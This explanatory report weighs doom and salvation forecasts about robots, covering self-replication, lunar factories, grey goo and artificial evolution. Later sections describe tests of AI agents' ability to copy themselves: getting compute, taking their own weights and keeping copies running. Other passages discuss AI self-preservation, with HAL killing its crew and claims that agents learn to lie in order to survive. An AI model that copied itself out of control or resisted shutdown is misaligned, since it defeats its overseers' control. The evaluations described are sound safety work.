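# Robot doom and robot paradise: the arguments for each forecast and how well they stand up

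## The two forecasts and the people who made them

Since the late 1980s, a small group of roboticists, inventors and technology writers has predicted that machines will equal and then surpass human beings, in most versions before the middle of the twenty-first century. Their predictions describe two extremes, a damnation scenario in which intelligent machines destroy, enslave or displace humanity, and a salvation scenario in which they end scarcity and make death avoidable. The religious terms are apt because, according to Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, popular authors on robotics use Jewish and Christian themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority, even though almost all of them reject the God of those faiths.

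The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks said in a panel discussion for Discover magazine that a robot senses the world, does some computation and decides on an action outside its own body. A chess program is not a robot by this definition because it moves nothing. In this report, an agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions and has no body. Many arguments about the motives of robots also apply to agents, but arguments about mines, factories and metal parts apply only to robots. The singularity is a predicted period of machine-driven change too fast for people to foresee or follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that it would come in 2045. In a passage from the book quoted in The New York Review of Books, he expects "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability".

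### Precursors

The fear is much older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter that applied Darwin's theory to machinery. He wrote that people were making machines more self-regulating every day and would in the course of ages find themselves "the inferior race", a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*. He expected humans to begin by looking after the machines and helping them breed, much as farmers do with livestock, before the roles reversed. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants' remedy is to destroy most of their machines. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* contrasts this response with the "extinctionist prophets" of modern robotics.

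E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, made the machine's upkeep the centre of *The Machine Stops* (1909). His Machine has a "mending apparatus" that repairs everything else, and *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts how the story ends in catastrophe when the apparatus itself falls into disrepair. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", have a similar weakness because they cannot reproduce. They revolt and kill every human but one, but before dying the humans destroy the process for manufacturing robots, and the robots cannot work it out for themselves. According to HowStuffWorks' *10 Evil Robots Bent on Destroying Humanity*, they are dying out when two of them learn to love and the last man alters the female so that she can bear children.

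The hopeful forecast also has a nineteenth-century predecessor. In 1833 John Etzler published *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men*, a plan for a world without work. His machines would run on wind, waves, tides and sunlight. Water towers would store energy for calm or dark hours, because he wanted power that worked day and night "without food or wages", a phrase quoted in *Afterword* (2024). Etzler did not have intelligent machines in mind; later writers added a worker that could also see and plan.

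### Moravec, Kurzweil and Warwick

Hans Moravec, who helped found the large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the old theme into an engineering forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988), he speculated about preserving a person while replacing every part of the body and brain with artificial ones. He set out the timetable and the arithmetic behind it in *The Age of Robots* (1993).

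Moravec compared the circuitry of the human retina with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion computations a second to do the retina's job at the same speed. Scaling that up to the whole brain gave him ten trillion operations a second, equal to ten thousand average supercomputers of the day. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. If that continued, hardware would match the brain in less than fifty years.

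He based his software forecast on what had happened in robotics. Reasoning had turned out to be easy for computers, while seeing and handling objects had been very hard, and he thought researchers should add abilities in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them. On that basis he forecast four generations of "universal" (general-purpose) robots, which he rated in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

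| Period | Computing power (MIPS) | Moravec's comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General-purpose perception, handling and movement |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from its own successes and failures |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world before acting in it |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning and understanding language |

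Robots of the last generation would take orders as general as "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot", and would design their own successors. The figures were never very firm. Three million MIPS is three trillion instructions a second, less than a third of Moravec's own estimate for the brain. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he put the requirement at 100 trillion and expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Such estimates also predict only when a fast enough computer might exist, not when anyone will have written the programs it needs.

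In *Robot* (1999), Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, placental mammals from the north, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argued, robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until no human could afford the necessities of life. Taxes on those industries could support people in comfort and delay that outcome, perhaps for a long while, as he had already proposed in *The Age of Robots* (1993). In that paper, voters also write laws directly into the software of robot companies, and any human who wants to become a robot must give up legal standing and leave Earth. Out in space, these emigrants would be bound by no mandatory law and would redesign themselves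 as they pleased. Companies whose parent firms had failed would do the same. Their built-in laws would matter less and less as they altered themselves, though he thought they would probably keep much of corporate law. Moravec calls both kinds "Exes" and expects the stronger to absorb the weaker, including humans who stay too long on Earth before converting.

His forecast therefore contains both scenarios: humans first have a long paid retirement, and then machines replace them. He was at peace with this because he thought of the machines as worthy successors. That is a value judgement, and someone who shares all his technical expectations can reject it.

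Kurzweil first became known for a reading machine for the blind. His *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared at almost the same time as *Robot*. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999) noted three books on the theme within a few months, the third by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT's Media Lab. Unlike Moravec, who expected humanity to hand over to its successors, Kurzweil expected people to merge with robotic technology step by step. They would gain something close to immortality, partly through mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind from the brain into a machine. By 2005 he had added nanobots, molecule-sized robots that would work inside the body and reverse ageing.

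Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, drew the harshest picture of the three. His *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998) has a chapter set in 2050, and Jim Fehlinger copied part of it to a mailing list in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* (1999). In that chapter, humans have machine masters, rather than losing a contest over prices as they do in Moravec's forecast. The machines keep many of them as general labourers, who are useful because they can follow orders in a very limited vocabulary, though very slowly by the machines' standards.

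### Bill Joy changes the verdict

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In the autumn of 1998 he was in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument from a conference panel. Kurzweil held that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Searle's objection, if correct, weakens the paradise forecast more than the doom forecast, because people could not live on in unconscious machines but could still be crowded out by them.

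Joy had taken such talk for science fiction, but Kurzweil's record as an inventor made him listen, and Kurzweil gave him part of his unpublished book. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, describes the passage that troubled Joy most. It supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, people let the machines make the decisions. Society drifts into dependence on them, without people handing over power in a single act or machines seizing it. The decisions that keep society running grow too complex for human minds, and eventually turning the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second case, people keep control, but it belongs to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's labour. The elite may kill the masses, let them dwindle, or look after them like domestic animals. Joy then learned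 that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning.

He then read Moravec's *Robot*, which he thought supported Kaczynski, and flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

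Joy agreed with the optimists about the engineering. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, to run into physical limits around 2010. He then learned of progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, and came to believe that Moore's law could continue for another thirty years. He concluded that by 2030 industry would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". He thought an intelligent robot was possible by the same year, and he saw only a small step from there to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He also repeated the optimists' list of benefits, describing the dreams of robotics as a life of leisure while machines work and near immortality through downloading the mind.

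He rejected their confidence about where all this led. He doubted that a downloaded person would still be that person, or human in any sense we understand. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, without much success, and had come to believe that engineers overestimate their own designs. He worried most about self-replication, in which a machine makes working copies of itself that can make more copies. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, but one robot can become many. He saw the same danger in genetic engineering and in nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter atom by atom. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would enable a small group or even one person to cause mass destruction.

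Joy quoted two estimates of the odds, and neither reassured him. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy thought that defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against, and that people who fled into space might well take their problems along. He proposed relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up technologies that are too dangerous, and cited the United States' abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent.

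Joy's case is weakest on robots. The most concrete disasters in his essay are an engineered plague and "gray goo", microscopic replicators that could reduce the biosphere to dust in days, and neither requires an intelligent machine. He infers that robots will be intelligent from how fast processors will become, although he also remarks that in years of designing software and chips he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. His best evidence is the unreliability of software. Engineers who cannot write dependable programs may well fail to make a robot safe, but they may also fail to make a robot species at all. The essay does establish the more limited point that a person could accept nearly all of Kurzweil and Moravec's engineering claims and still expect a disaster, so the optimism had to rest on something besides the engineering.

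### The claims behind each forecast

The damnation scenario in its full form makes three claims:

- Robots will reproduce without people. They will find the materials and energy, make the parts and assemble working copies of themselves.
- Robots will use violence to survive, against people who threaten to stop them or who compete with them for resources.
- People will have no working fail-safe, meaning a design feature that puts a machine into a harmless state when something goes wrong.

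The salvation scenario makes two:

- Robots will bring abundance, a state in which machine labour makes most goods and services so cheap that few people lack them.
- Intelligent machines will make death avoidable, by repairing the body indefinitely or by giving the mind another place to run.

Few of these writers make all of these claims. Joy mainly fears reproduction, while Kaczynski mainly fears that people will drift into being unable to switch the machines off. The claim about violence comes more from Čapek and films such as *The Terminator* (1984) than from Moravec, whose robots ruin people by outbidding them. The claims about violence and fail-safes also apply to software agents. The claim about reproduction applies less simply, because a program can copy itself as a file onto any suitable computer, while a robot has to be built in a factory.

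### Brooks between the camps

Brooks directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and chaired the robot manufacturer iRobot. He expected neither outcome, but he conceded a good deal to both sides. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he argues that humans are themselves machines, made of biomolecules that interact by rules. Since these machines have emotions and consciousness, he reasons, nothing in principle stops a machine of silicon and steel from having them too. In the Salon interview *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), he was asked whether such robots would want to survive and be able to reproduce. He replied that nobody knew how to build them, but that he saw no reason it should be impossible.

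He argued that people would keep robots under control. Engineers will build them one after another over decades, he told Salon, keeping the traits they like and putting controls in "when we don't like uppity robots." He thought a lone genius was about as likely to build a monster in secret as somebody was to build a 747 in his backyard. Hillis had given Joy much the same answer. Joy and Kaczynski also expect small steps, each of them sensible when somebody takes it, but they conclude that people will therefore notice the danger too late. So the dispute is over whether people can recognise a bad trait and remove it while they still have the power to do so. Gradual progress gives them more chances to act but doesn't guarantee that they will, especially if the trait is profitable.

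Brooks's second answer sounds closer to Kurzweil. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) predicted that robots would never take over from us because there would be no unmodified "us" left to take over from. Thousands of deaf people already had implants wired to their nerves, and a colleague at his laboratory walked on prototype robot legs. Brooks expected people who had merged with machines in this way to stay a step ahead of pure robots, but he gave no reason why they would. An implant has to work with a living brain and be put in by surgery, limits that a robot's designer doesn't face. The line "We will be taking over from ourselves" in *Flesh and Machines*, quoted on the Stanford web page *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, may also be little comfort to someone who fears displacement.

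Brooks disagreed with Kurzweil about immortality. He told Salon that downloading a mind might be impossible for the next three or four hundred years, because a person's consciousness may be too closely bound up with one particular brain. Their disagreement stemmed from their views on software. In *Review of Flesh and Machines*, Kurzweil (2002) was pleased that Brooks agreed computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades. Brooks objected that Kurzweil had no method for creating the programs and neglected the hormones, the neurotransmitters and the body. Kurzweil answered that researchers would learn the brain's principles by reverse-engineering it, and that its chemistry was easier to model than its neurons.

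Brooks suspected that biology contains some mathematical idea nobody has yet found, which he nicknamed "the juice". His evidence came from artificial life, the attempt to build lifelike systems in computers. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray filled a simulated computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves with occasional random errors. Parasites soon evolved that got larger programs to copy them, and then parasites on the parasites. Very little of interest followed, despite years of further work and experiments on thousands of linked computers. Brooks admitted that he had no data to show what was missing. But the stalled experiments count against the idea that replication plus computing power is enough to produce an intelligent species, which is close to what Joy had assumed.

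### The forecasts in the 2020s

Both forecasts still have advocates in 2026, though the argument has largely moved from robots to software agents. Kurzweil restated the hopeful forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and kept the date of 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. "It" is a superhuman artificial intelligence, which they say would not need robot bodies at first. Yudkowsky was once much closer to the enthusiasts. In the exchange that Fehlinger joined in October 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear the outcome if all of humanity could face the creation of a greater intelligence with Warwick's enthusiasm.

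## Whether robots could reproduce without people

Joy feared self-replication more than anything about robots, because one robot could become many. But the term covers several abilities, and engineers have demonstrated some far more convincingly than others.

Copying software is the easiest kind of reproduction, but it doesn't produce more machines. Programmers had already written self-copying programs in many languages when Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a proposed factory for the Moon.

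A robot can also assemble a copy of itself from modules that people supply. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a tower of four motorised cubes that built a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People placed the new cubes within the tower's reach, and each cube already contained its motor and electronics. The more work that goes into making the modules, the weaker the evidence that robots could reproduce on their own. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a single missing fuse into an otherwise complete robot.

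Building a robot from raw materials is much harder. The system has to mine and refine ore, make many kinds of parts and assemble them, using energy it collects itself. No machine has done this. For natural selection to act on robots, they would also need to reproduce with heritable variation, meaning that copies differ slightly and pass the differences on. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, a chapter on the history of the idea, calls machines that can reproduce this way "evo-replicators" and plain copiers "standard-replicators". Joy's robot species would need both abilities, so self-copying programs and stacking cubes are weak evidence for it.

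### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. He outlined his ideas in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. According to a well-known argument, this was impossible because a machine would need a complete description of itself to build a copy. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

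Von Neumann's machine, as Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set it out, has four parts. A constructor (A) builds any machine whose description it receives. A copier (B) duplicates descriptions. A controller (C) switches the other two on and off. The fourth part is a description of A, B and C, written f(A + B + C). The machine then reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it.
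2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the description as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The constructor joins the duplicate description to the new machine, which can now do the same.

The description covers only the other three parts, so it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. The copier can duplicate the description without interpreting it. Molecular biologists later found that living cells also use the same information in two ways. Ribosomes use genetic instructions to build proteins, while the enzyme DNA polymerase copies those instructions for the next cell.

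If the description also covers some extra device, D, the machine builds a D along with every copy of itself. D could be a useful product, which would make the machine a general-purpose factory. An accidental change to D's part of the description would also pass to later generations. Such inherited changes mattered to von Neumann. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he said explicitly that his scheme was not the simplest way for a machine to copy itself, because he was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution.

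Von Neumann's scheme shows that self-replication involves no logical contradiction, but it leaves out most of the engineering. The physical version of the machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up one part at a time, checks it against a list on its instruction tape and throws it back if it is the wrong one, so someone must already have made the parts. The design also leaves out fuel, energy and self-repair, as *From Idea to Reality* points out. Von Neumann worked out only one version in detail, an abstract one on a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. A single machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran this version on a computer until the 1990s, when Pesavento described a somewhat simplified form of it in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

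The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* have the means to build more robots but lack the instructions. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, they already do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but the formula for their living material is locked in a safe.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education assembled a team at the University of Santa Clara to consider, among other things, how a machine could reproduce without a supply of ready-made parts. The team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, unpack itself over a year and cover a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig a circular pit around the site and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements with acid. Other sections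 would cast parts from metal and basalt, trim them with lasers, make electronics and assemble new machines. A canopy of solar cells would supply the first seed with about 1.7 megawatts of power.

The growth figures that made the study famous rest on an assumed replication time of one year. The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, and Freitas and Merkle report that it chose one year for similar reasons. In the team's table, setup takes the first year, and after ten working years 512 factories together produce 51,200 tons a year.

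The table also has a faster column, in which all the factories work together on each new copy. If *N* factories share the job perfectly, the next copy takes only 1/*N* of a year, and the number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of doubling. After ten working years, 12,367 factories produce 1.2 million tons a year. After eighteen, output reaches 3.7 billion tons a year, close to the team's figure for the industrial output of humanity. Perfect sharing is unlikely, because a thousand factories cannot all usefully help to build one more. Each working year in the table takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night.

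Even without such delays, exponential growth would not last. As factories spread across a flat surface, the inner ones eventually run out of room, and unless they can send materials outward, only those at the edge can build new ones. Freitas and Merkle add that real replicators would wear out or suffer damage, and that their owners might switch them to other work once there were enough.

### The last few percent

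All of these figures assume closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a replicating system can supply without outside help. Freitas and Gilbreath also include information, meaning the ability to control the whole process. For each item, engineers have to ask whether the factory can make it at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. Filling any gap requires another machine, which has parts of its own. If each part adds an average of one or more new parts to the list, the list never ends. If each adds an average of half a part, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 and stops. At nine-tenths, it stops at 10,000.

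Earlier studies of space factories that made other products, rather than copies of themselves, had put closure of matter at 90 to 96 percent. The remaining 4 to 10 percent consisted of "vitamin parts" from Earth, which were light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The 1980 team aimed for 100 percent closure in materials, parts and energy, but allowed people on Earth to supply some of the control.

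It calculated closure for chemical elements from the quantity of soil the factory would have to process. It divided each element's share of the factory by the product of its share of the soil and the fraction the chemical plant could recover, which it assumed was 93 percent. The result is the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of new factory. Lunar soil from the dark plains is 6.8 percent aluminium, so a factory that is one-tenth aluminium needs 0.10 ÷ (0.068 × 0.93), or about 1.6 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of that soil, so a factory that is one percent copper needs nearly 750 kilograms. When the plant extracts one element after another from the same soil, the total needed is the amount required for the scarcest element.

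A factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to get all its material locally. The team cut this to 45 kilograms by designing a factory that used only 18 elements. With all the mixes, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory could supply more than 90 percent of the material, but getting the last few percent took ten to a thousand times as much digging. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to get 90 to 95 percent from the soil and import the rest.

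These calculations show only that the elements are there. To show that the factory could make every part, someone would have to list each screw, spring and bearing and the tool that makes it. Microchips look hardest to make. The team allotted seven tons to its chip plant, but a single lithography machine for printing today's most advanced chips weighs more than 100 tons. A lunar factory could use coarser chips, which simpler equipment can print, but its robots would then have to see, plan and carry out repairs with much less computing power.

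A small shortfall in closure greatly slows growth. Suppose a 100-ton factory is already running, and it and every copy make one new copy a year. After ten years there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, factories, including the original. (The NASA table has half as many because of its set-up year.) Now suppose closure is 96 percent, so each copy needs four tons of imported parts, and rockets can deliver at most 400 tons a year. No more than 100 factories can then be added each year.

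| Year | Factories with unlimited imports | Imports they need that year (tons) | Factories with 400 tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 128 | 256 | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 | 228 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 428 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | 1,428 |

The limit makes no difference for the first seven years. From the eighth year, the factories can make only 100 copies a year, however many there are. Raising closure to 99 percent would lift this to 400 copies a year, but growth would still be linear. To keep doubling, the factories need either complete closure or imports that double as well. Whoever supplies the last four percent can also stop the growth by withholding it. This dependence on imports helps explain why *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats near-total closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue for self-replication.

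A good reply is that robots could take over jobs in the existing industrial civilisation until none were left for people, so they would not need to fit one into 100 tons. The world economy already has complete closure, since people and machines together make every machine, including the machines that make machines. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a self-replicating organism made of humans and machines. The team admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and this is still unknown.

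This route fits Moravec's forecast of robot industries that grow up inside the human economy, and Kaczynski's forecast that people will drift into dependence on machines, but not the forecast of a lone escaped robot that multiplies in the wild. A robot economy of this kind would need mines, power stations, chip plants and transport, and people would have to build or hand over most of them first.

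### Grey goo

Very small replicators, such as the grey goo that Joy feared, might not need heavy industry. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had raised the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Freitas (2000) tried to work out how fast such replicators could consume the biosphere, a process he called "ecophagy". His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, appeared in the same month as Joy's essay and considers replicators made largely of diamond-like carbon.

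Freitas estimated that a minimal replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. With no obstacles, a population starting from one replicator could in theory convert all the carbon in living things in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. He then considered what would slow this down.

- Replicators that drift on the wind would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release. This is a weak limit, because an attacker could release them at many places at once.
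- Replicators built to existing designs would need more sulphur than living things or rocks readily provide. Waiting for it could make each generation 19 to 41 times as long, although a different design might need less.
- Ordinary rock holds too little energy to power them, so the danger is confined mainly to the living surface of the planet. Even there, biomass may not hold enough chemical energy to turn all its carbon into diamond-like machinery.
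- Rearranging so much matter gives off heat. If the replicators worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would give people time to respond. He also thought such replicators were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be so hard to design. His argument is more reassuring about an accident than about an attack. The 20 months help only if somebody is watching and has a defence ready, and a warming of 4°C would be a disaster in itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* concedes that effective countermeasures, which should be feasible, would take significant effort to develop.

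He also described an "aerovore", a replicator that would feed on air alone. In a message to a mailing list in May 2000, Hal Finney found the idea interesting but doubted that anyone could build one. An aerovore could contain only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and most of the larger designs that engineers had published needed other elements too.

In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued that nanoscale robots could not build copies of themselves atom by atom. He calculated that one robot placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make roughly an ounce of material, so only self-copying robots could produce useful amounts. He raised two objections to such robots. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that a robot would have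 to guide every atom near the reaction site to control the reaction, and there is no room for that many arms. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that atoms would bond to the arm and not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed arms that pick up individual atoms. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position and bring them together, and ribosomes already follow instructions to build things at that scale. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley conceded that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water and so could never make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would work dry, by mechanical positioning, and the two did not reach agreement.

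Laboratory work has since given each of them some support. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back, which showed that atoms do not always stick to the tool. But nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself.

Drexler later concluded that the self-copying robot was unnecessary. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a molecular factory could be a fixed machine that runs on purified chemicals and takes its instructions from outside. It could make the parts for a second factory, and those two could make the parts for two more, so output would grow exponentially although no single device could survive or reproduce on its own. This answers Smalley's point about quantity. It would also let designers forbid free-living replicators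 without giving up the benefits, though it would not stop someone from building one on purpose.

The Foresight Institute's *self replicating machines and risk* goes further and argues that self-copying is a poor test of danger. It compares a machine that can copy itself with a more capable one that has the same range of products and can make the first machine, but cannot copy itself. The second machine would be worth more to a hostile government. A machine's other products may therefore matter more than its ability to copy itself.

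### Whether machines would evolve

Von Neumann's scheme allows inherited changes, and the damnation scenario often assumes that these changes would keep making robots better. Computer experiments offer little support for that assumption.

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first of these simulations at night on a computer in Princeton in 1953. His world was a strip of squares that could each hold a number, and every number copied itself a fixed distance to the left or right. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different one appeared there, which served as a mutation. The system adapted and then stabilized. Barricelli complained that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

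He then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with help from another number nearby. Cooperating groups formed, repaired damage and acquired parasites. Later he had the groups compete for space by playing a simple board game. In some runs they improved, but in at least one a parasite ended the progress.

Much the same happened four decades later with Tom Ray's self-copying programs, in a system called Tierra. Brooks added two more cases to his argument that artificial evolution stalls. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, whose bodies and control circuits changed together. He selected them for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light, and some evolved effective and very odd ways of moving. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved simple robots in a simulation, selected those that travelled farthest and made the winners with a 3D printer,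 after which people snapped in the motors. The robots crawled, but they could not print anything, and all the variation and selection happened inside a computer that people ran.

In each case evolution found clever solutions to a small problem and then mostly stopped. The simplicity of these worlds may be enough to explain this, though Brooks suspected a missing principle. When creatures are scored only on the distance they travel, selection favors only better crawling. The experiments were also tiny compared with biological evolution, so they cannot show that artificial evolution must stall.

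More recent work avoids part of the problem by making the changes less random. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the better versions. It found a way to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps than the best general method known since 1969. People still chose the problems and wrote the tests, but successive generations of robots could improve through design, without natural selection. Freitas and Gilbreath expected engineers to redesign later lunar factories from Earth, and in Moravec's forecast the last generation of robots designs its own successors. The stalled experiments are therefore good evidence against a robot species arising by accident, and much weaker evidence against one designed by intelligent machines.

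### Robots and agents in 2025 and 2026

Robots can now add to their own bodies if people supply the pieces. In July 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described the Truss Link, a motorised bar that can lengthen and shorten, and that joins other bars with magnets at its ends. Loose bars crawled together into flat shapes and then folded into three-dimensional ones. A robot shaped like a tetrahedron picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The researchers call this "robot metabolism". Like the Cornell cubes, however, the robots are built from finished modules that contain motors, batteries and electronics, and they cannot make these modules themselves.

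Robots have helped build robots in factories for more than forty years. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open an "unmanned" plant in November 1980 where robots would make other robots. It was to have 100 human supervisors at first and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output. Fanuc later ran some of its production unattended for weeks at a time.

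Makers of humanoid robots now have similar plans. In February 2025 the American company Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil said that Apptronik's humanoids would sort and deliver parts in the factory that builds them, and eventually help assemble new ones. The following month a rival, Figure, announced a plant designed to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, where its own robots would do some of the work. Both announcements describe intentions more than results.

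People still design the products, set up and repair the lines, deal with faults and do much of the fiddly work, such as threading cables. The factories also buy chips, magnets, bearings and batteries from long chains of suppliers. By the NASA study's standard, a plant where robots do all the assembly has automated only the last step of production.

Software agents are closer than robots to copying themselves without help. In April 2025 Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *RepliBench*, which tests the skills an AI model would need to copy itself. They divided the task into four stages: getting money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own files, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping it running. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the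 20 groups of tasks. Models did well where security was simple but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave success rates on tests of this kind of 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025. These tests measure separate skills in simplified settings. An agent that completed each of four independent stages 60 percent of the time would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time, though a program can often try again easily. Models have also improved since then, so a failure in 2025 is poor evidence that a task is still too hard in late 2026.

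An agent that mastered every stage could multiply quickly, because the world has many suitable computers. Once it filled those, its numbers could grow only as fast as people built more chips and power stations.

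## Whether robots would use violence to survive

Robots that could reproduce would still need a reason to attack people, and in fiction that reason is usually survival. The website Human Progress opens its case against fearing such attacks with a scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 cuts off the crew's oxygen and disables their hibernation systems after they decide to disconnect it.

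### Where a will to survive could come from

Animals avoid death because those that didn't left fewer descendants. If robots copied themselves with small inherited differences, variants that were better at escaping destruction would likewise become more common, without anyone intending it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari appealed to evolution at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, saying that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that the last four years had shown that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) questioned his view of evolution and whether a machine can want things at all.

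No robot yet reproduces with inherited variation, so a survival drive of this kind is hypothetical. Developers choose which AI systems to copy and which to delete, much as dog breeders choose which puppies to breed from, and they can select for obedience. Critics quoted in *The Selfish Machine* similarly argue that natural selection shaped humans and gorillas but not AI, so AI need not share their urge to dominate. But breeders sometimes get traits they never intended. A company that kept whichever version of an AI its customers were most reluctant to give up would be selecting for something like a survival skill.

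Designers also build self-protection into robots. A Roomba vacuum cleaner checks for stairs so that it won't fall down them, and it returns to its charging station when it needs power. Robert Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, argues that a more advanced robot without such habits would collide with things, overheat and never go for repairs. He distinguishes these habits from a fear of death, which makes sense for animals that must live long enough to raise their young but isn't needed for a robot to have the habits.

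Fisher would also limit the habits, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics do by putting human safety and human orders first. He proposes that a robot score each possible action by adding up its effects on the health of the people involved, the well-being of society and the robot's own mind, each multiplied by a weight. The robot's body would count for much less than its mind. If designers give the robot's mind too much weight, the highest-scoring action can be to let somebody die. Fisher expects any such limits to be "soft", because a mind complex enough to need them will run into rules that contradict one another.

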